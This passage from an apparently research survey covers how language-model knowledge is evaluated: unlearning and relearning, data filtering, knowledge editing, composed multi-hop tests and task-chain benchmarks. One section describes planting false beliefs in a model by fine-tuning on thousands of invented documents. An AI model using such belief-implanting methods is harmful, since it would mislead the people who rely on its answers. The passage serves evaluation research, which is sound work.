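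The damage was hard to repair. Ko and colleagues took a model unlearned with one of the other methods and trained it on the questions it had started to fail. The share of harmful responses rose from zero to 10% or 90%, depending on how they trained it. When they instead added the questions to the retain set and unlearned again, harmful responses stayed at zero, but the search found new gaps each time.

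### Keeping the knowledge out of the training text

A developer can avoid some of these problems by never teaching the model the hazardous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents about potentially dangerous biology. An automatic filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter version removed every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the training documents. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and let some through. Neither version noticeably harmed the models' other abilities.

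Before O'Brien and colleagues could find out whether filtering had worked, they had to deal with a weakness in WMDP. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of its biology questions right. After the usual correction for guessing, that score would suggest knowledge of 28% of the answers, even though the strategy requires no knowledge of biology. They had trained their unfiltered model only until it scored 50%, so on the full test it would have been hard to tell knowledge from test-taking tricks.

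They made two stricter versions of the set of 1,273 biology questions. For the first, they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which removed nearly a third and left 868. For the second, they kept 1,076 questions that make sense without a list of options, and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately.

The filtered models performed at chance when they couldn't compare the options. On the 868 multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models given circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles how a model processes harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions explain some of the other results that appeared only in that format. In a separate experiment, they added false biology documents to the training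 text, and the models often did better on the test. They think the documents may have made the models familiar enough with biology to use such tricks, even though the documents taught no correct facts. An audit that relies on the full WMDP could therefore overestimate what a filtered model knows.

Filtering removes whole documents, so the remaining text may still contain clues from which a model could infer a missing fact. A broad filter reduces this risk by removing much of the related material, but it also removes harmless documents that use the same terms. O'Brien and colleagues chose to risk removing too much rather than too little.

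A filtered model can also use facts given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Models that had also gone through circuit breaking did not, because that method had impaired their ability to use such material in the prompt.

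An audit without documents can therefore overestimate how much protection filtering gives when the model can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the documents without the model, so the model might add little. How much it adds depends on how much help the person needs to understand the documents. The 1,000 questions don't measure this, because the researchers asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract. The results show that filtered models can find an answer in a passage, but not whether they could explain a difficult paper to a beginner or apply it to a new problem.

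## What tests that combine facts add to an evaluation

A recall question shows whether a model can state one fact, while a composed question, which is meant to require several facts together, shows whether the model can use them. But when a model gets a composed question wrong, it is often unclear whether it lacked a fact or failed to use one. Researchers who edit models can largely avoid this problem because they put the fact into the model and can check that the model states it before they test anything else.

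### Changing one fact and checking what follows

Knowledge editing changes a particular fact in a trained model without retraining the model from scratch. If an edit makes a model name Rishi Sunak instead of Boris Johnson as British prime minister, the model should also change its answer about who is married to the prime minister. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests this with multi-hop questions. Many of its edits are deliberately false. In one case, two edits make James Watt the creator of the film robot WALL-E and move the headquarters of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The edited model should then answer that the employer of WALL-E's creator is based in Beijing instead of Emeryville, where Pixar is.

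Researchers edited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using ROME, a method that rewrites a fact in one layer of the network. Afterwards, GPT-J recalled 88.3% of the new facts, but its accuracy on the multi-hop questions fell from 40.5% to 7.4%. With written reasoning it reached 19.9%, about half its score before the edits. It could recall every fact in the chain for 84.6% of the questions. Its compositionality gap, the share of those questions it still got wrong, was at least 91%, compared with about 60% before editing. The scoring was also generous, because the model needed to answer only one of three wordings of each question correctly. An evaluator who asked only direct questions would have thought the edits had worked.

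Marriage to the prime minister is only one kind of consequence. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested six kinds in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. The examples below come from an edit that gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| What should happen after the edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Facts that follow by logic change too | Prince is now Carminowe's sibling |
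| The new fact leads on to others | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's |
| Other facts lead to the new one | The founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) has a new sibling |
| The fact holds under other names | So does Prince Roger Nelson |
| Other correct answers survive | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Unrelated facts stay the same | Prince has the same mother as before |

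Average accuracy was only 38–66%. The edits nearly always carried over to other names for the same person, so a test that only renamed the subject would have missed most of the failures. Putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" worked better than changing the weights, by 29 points for one model. The models could therefore use a new fact when it was in the prompt, much as models can reverse a sentence in the prompt that they can't reverse from memory.

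Newer editing methods do better. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) found that ROME left GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, with 61.5% accuracy on single facts and 12.5% on multi-hop questions. The paper's own method, which changes only the parts of the network involved in the multi-hop reasoning, reached 73.9% and 49.0%, roughly halving the gap.

### Where the new fact comes in the question

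A composed test can also miss the failure it is meant to find. For example, a model might have just learned that a novelist, Lena Hart, is now a citizen of Japan. One two-hop question might give the title of her best-known book and require the author's country of citizenship. The answer is "Japan", the word the model has just learned to produce. Another might require the head of state of the country where Hart is a citizen. To answer it, the model has to go from Japan, the bridge entity, to a fact it had already learned.

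*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) separated MQuAKE questions that end in a newly learned fact from those that use it as a bridge to the answer. In the usual test for Qwen 2.5 7B, 241 of the 300 questions ended in the new fact. Models that had learned the facts by ordinary fine-tuning got 81–89% of such questions right. On 213 questions where the new fact was the bridge, three models answered about 30% correctly without written reasoning, although they could state 97–100% of the new facts. Qwen's overall score of 71% on the usual test would suggest that it could use most of what it had learned.

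The three models had answered 51–54% of the same 213 questions correctly with their original facts, so the questions weren't too hard. Shi found that fine-tuning had trained the models to output the new answer but had barely changed the internal representation at the point where the second look-up begins, so in effect that look-up still started from Hart's old country. When Shi replaced this representation with the one the model forms on reading the new country's name, Qwen's accuracy roughly doubled. This result supports Balesni and colleagues' suspicion that a name's output form can't start the next look-up.

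*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) also describes this failure, calling it the "Knowing-Using Gap". But models handle facts from their original training differently from newly added ones, as the 51–54% figure shows. Tests of edited models may therefore exaggerate how badly a model uses hazardous knowledge from its original training. Rare technical facts could be an exception if the model saw them in only a few documents.

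### A false fact about cake

MQuAKE's questions have short right answers, unlike most tasks people give a model. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether a model uses an implanted fact in more realistic work. One of their 24 false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature safety procedures for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. They didn't ask for the baking temperature in any of these tasks, but a model that has absorbed the false fact should do each of them differently.

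They implanted the facts in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. Editing the weights directly with a successor to ROME mostly failed to change how the model did the tasks. Persuasive instructions in the prompt worked, but the model often abandoned the false fact when another model argued against it. Fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents about the fact, mixed with ordinary web text, worked best. The model then usually acted on the false fact and defended it, unless the fact was absurd. The variety of the documents mattered a lot, which may explain why Shi's models, trained on only a handful of sentences per fact, did much worse. Another possible reason is that these tasks let Llama write at length, while Shi required immediate answers.

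A model can also use a claim that it rejects when asked to examine it. After learning a false inverse cube law of gravity, the model applied it to physics problems, but it could also identify the law as the error in a text when asked to find one. A direct question and a practical task can therefore give opposite impressions of the same model. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because another language model judged the responses, and Slocum and colleagues left out those too ambiguous to classify.

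### Missing facts, unnoticed facts and misused facts

A composed question is more useful if the evaluator can tell why the model failed it. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeBerg*, wrote 4,800 multiple-choice questions that look simple but depend on a whole list of items. One of their examples concerns the 88 official constellations. To answer it, a model has to sort the constellations into groups, count each group and compare the totals. It can fail in three ways:

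- **Completeness:** it doesn't know all the constellations.
- **Awareness:** it doesn't realize that it needs the full list, and relies on the few that come to mind.
- **Application:** it has the list but sorts or counts wrongly.

To find out which failure mattered most, they gave 11 open models different kinds of help. Guessing would get 10–12.5% of the questions right.

| Help given with the question | Average accuracy |
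|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
| An instruction to list the relevant items first | 33.3% |
| The complete list of items | 33.9% |
| An instruction to reason step by step | 34.1% |
| Instructions to list the items and reason | 34.4% |
| The complete list and an instruction to reason | 46.8% |

The list alone added 2 points and reasoning alone added about 2, but together they added 15. An evaluator who tried one kind of help at a time would have concluded that neither made much difference. Someone using a model could supply the list from a good reference book, and the model could then do considerably better than it did without help. Even with both kinds of help, the models got more than half the questions wrong.

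How completely a model could write out a list barely predicted whether it could answer a question based on that list. Mistral Small 24B was among the best at writing out the lists but answered only 19.9% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3.5 27B was much worse at the lists and answered 44.2%. This matters for anyone who relies on recall scores, though the question format and scoring may explain part of it. A model can often choose the right option from an incomplete list, and answers in the wrong format were counted as incorrect.

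Stronger models fail for a similar mixture of reasons. Gemini 3 Flash scored 65.2% with step-by-step reasoning. Zhang and colleagues examined 100 of its mistakes by hand and attributed 42 to missing knowledge, 38 to application, 17 to awareness and 3 to faults in the test. A person using the model can look up a missing fact, and an expert might notice that the model has overlooked something, but a beginner may be unable to tell that it has misapplied a rule.

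### One model, four readings

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of test can change an auditor's conclusion. A model is given 1,000 two-hop questions, each asking for the street of the club where a band played its first gig. The model can recall both facts for 800 of them. It answers 480 of those 800 correctly without written reasoning and 760 with it, and it gets none of the other 200 right. A developer then tries to remove the model's knowledge of which club each band first played at. Direct recall of the clubs falls from 90% to 18%, and accuracy on the two-hop questions with written reasoning falls from 76% to 38%.

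| Measure | Calculation | What an auditor might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Compositionality gap, immediate answers | 1 − 480/800 = 40% | The model often can't combine facts it knows |
| Compositionality gap, written reasoning | 1 − 760/800 = 5% | The model can nearly always combine them |
| Forget quality, direct questions | 1 − 18/90 = 80% | Unlearning removed most of the knowledge |
| Forget quality, two-hop questions | 1 − 38/76 = 50% | People can still get half of the answers they could get before |

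Both gaps are correct. The 5% gap is the better guide to what a person could achieve with the model, since they can let it write out its reasoning before it answers. The 40% gap matters more to someone who supervises the model by reading that reasoning.

The two forget qualities conflict more seriously. After unlearning, the model names the right club for only 180 of the 1,000 bands but the right street for 380. At least 200 of those streets must belong to bands whose club it couldn't name. The model may still know these clubs but fail to state them, or it may have learned to link the bands directly to the streets. Some answers may be lucky guesses. An auditor who asked only direct questions would report that unlearning had removed 80% of the knowledge and would miss these 200 answers.

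The 50% shows that half of the answers are still available, but it doesn't prove that half of the clubs are still in the weights. That would be enough to fail the audit if the developer wanted to protect the streets. If only the clubs mattered, the auditor would have to find out how the model had arrived at its answers about the streets.

### A chain of practical tasks

Questions about facts, however cleverly combined, leave out most of the work in a real project. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, point out that question sets have shown that models have expert-level knowledge of biology, but not that this knowledge translates into work that takes many steps and uses software tools. They set out seven principles for tests of such work:

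- The tasks should measure abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, while giving away as little dangerous information as possible.
- The model should work as an agent, with the tools it would normally have.
- The tasks should together cover a wide range of abilities.
- They should also correspond to the steps of a whole path to harm, so that an evaluator can estimate whether a model could get to the end.
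- Scoring should be objective and repeatable, preferably done by software that checks what the model produced.
- An evaluator should be able to run the tests quickly on each new model.
- Human experts should attempt the same tasks under precisely described conditions.

This approach differs from a set of trivia chains mainly in its aim of covering a whole path. ABC-Bench has only three tasks, each corresponding to a step on one path, and it scores them separately. Liu and colleagues say that there are other steps it doesn't test. A similar test for bread might have the model choose ingredients, write a timetable and program a bread machine. A model that passed all three would clearly be able to do more than recall facts about bread, but the test wouldn't show whether its timetable suited its ingredients, or whether anyone could knead the dough.

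The tasks mostly involve writing code, which current models do well. Every model tested beat the median expert, but the experts had at most five hours, and on some tasks they would normally have used specialized design software instead of programming. The comparison therefore probably makes the models look better than they are. Liu and colleagues plan to add more tasks and more thorough tests of the parts that don't involve coding.

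### Objections to composed tests

Composed questions are longer than direct ones and often awkwardly worded, so a model may fail them for reasons unrelated to its use of facts. Researchers control for this in several ways. Cohen and colleagues tested only edits that had worked, and only with questions that the model could answer before the edit. This filter is sensible, but for recent facts it left only 29% of the questions for GPT-2 and 55% for GPT-3, so the results describe what these models knew best. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and the two-hop question separately, which shows whether a failure came from one of the single facts. Shi's comparison with the model's original facts is an even stronger control because it uses the same questions.

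Tests of unlearning also need a control that measures reasoning on other subjects, since unlearning can damage a model's reasoning in general. In the example about bands, the fall from 76% to 38% would mean little if accuracy on two-hop questions about rivers had also halved. Qian and colleagues checked reasoning on other subjects and found that the method with the best forget quality on one model had halved that model's reasoning ability.

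Shortcuts are harder to rule out. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their own questions may contain some, because a language model wrote them. *PokeMQA* (2023) addresses shortcuts by counting an answer as correct only if the model also gets every intermediate answer right. A model that named the right street for a band but the wrong club would get no credit. This works only when the model writes out its steps, so it can't be used for immediate answers. How much a shortcut matters depends on the purpose of the test. It makes a model look better at combining facts than it is, but a person who only wants the answer still gets it.

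A series of good scores on separate steps doesn't show that a model can complete the whole task. The obvious way to combine the scores is to multiply them. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the number of steps it can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to one half is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p),

which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this formula but stress that it assumes a constant error rate and no corrections. They tested the first assumption by asking models to keep a running total, with every number and every instruction supplied. Qwen3 32B was nearly perfect on the first step, yet its chance of an error-free run fell below one half within 15 steps.

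Part of the reason was that models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of previous steps, accuracy on later steps dropped. Models that reasoned in writing didn't have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that the error rate per step stayed stable as the task grew in a system designed for long tasks. Multiplying per-step accuracies can therefore overestimate the success of a model that compounds its mistakes and underestimate that of a model that catches them.

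Tests that cover only part of a chain can overstate a model's chance of finishing it. This is a good reason to interpret them carefully and to test the whole chain at once where that is safe. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of success on each of three tested steps and a 10% chance on a fourth that nobody tested. If the steps are independent, multiplying the three scores gives an 86% chance of finishing, but including the fourth step lowers it to about 9%. The chance would be higher for a person who could get help with the fourth step elsewhere.

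Finally, a detailed question may itself be dangerous to publish. A recall question reveals at most one fact, but a composed question also reveals which facts belong together and in what order, which for a hazardous subject could amount to part of a plan. Most of the studies in this section avoid the problem by using harmless facts, so their results apply to dangerous knowledge only by analogy. Liu and colleagues did test hazardous abilities, but left the most sensitive prompt out of their paper. They say that the tasks cover only abilities already documented in public, and judge that the benefits of systematic testing outweigh the remaining risk. However, outside researchers can't check whether a withheld question was fair or contained a shortcut.
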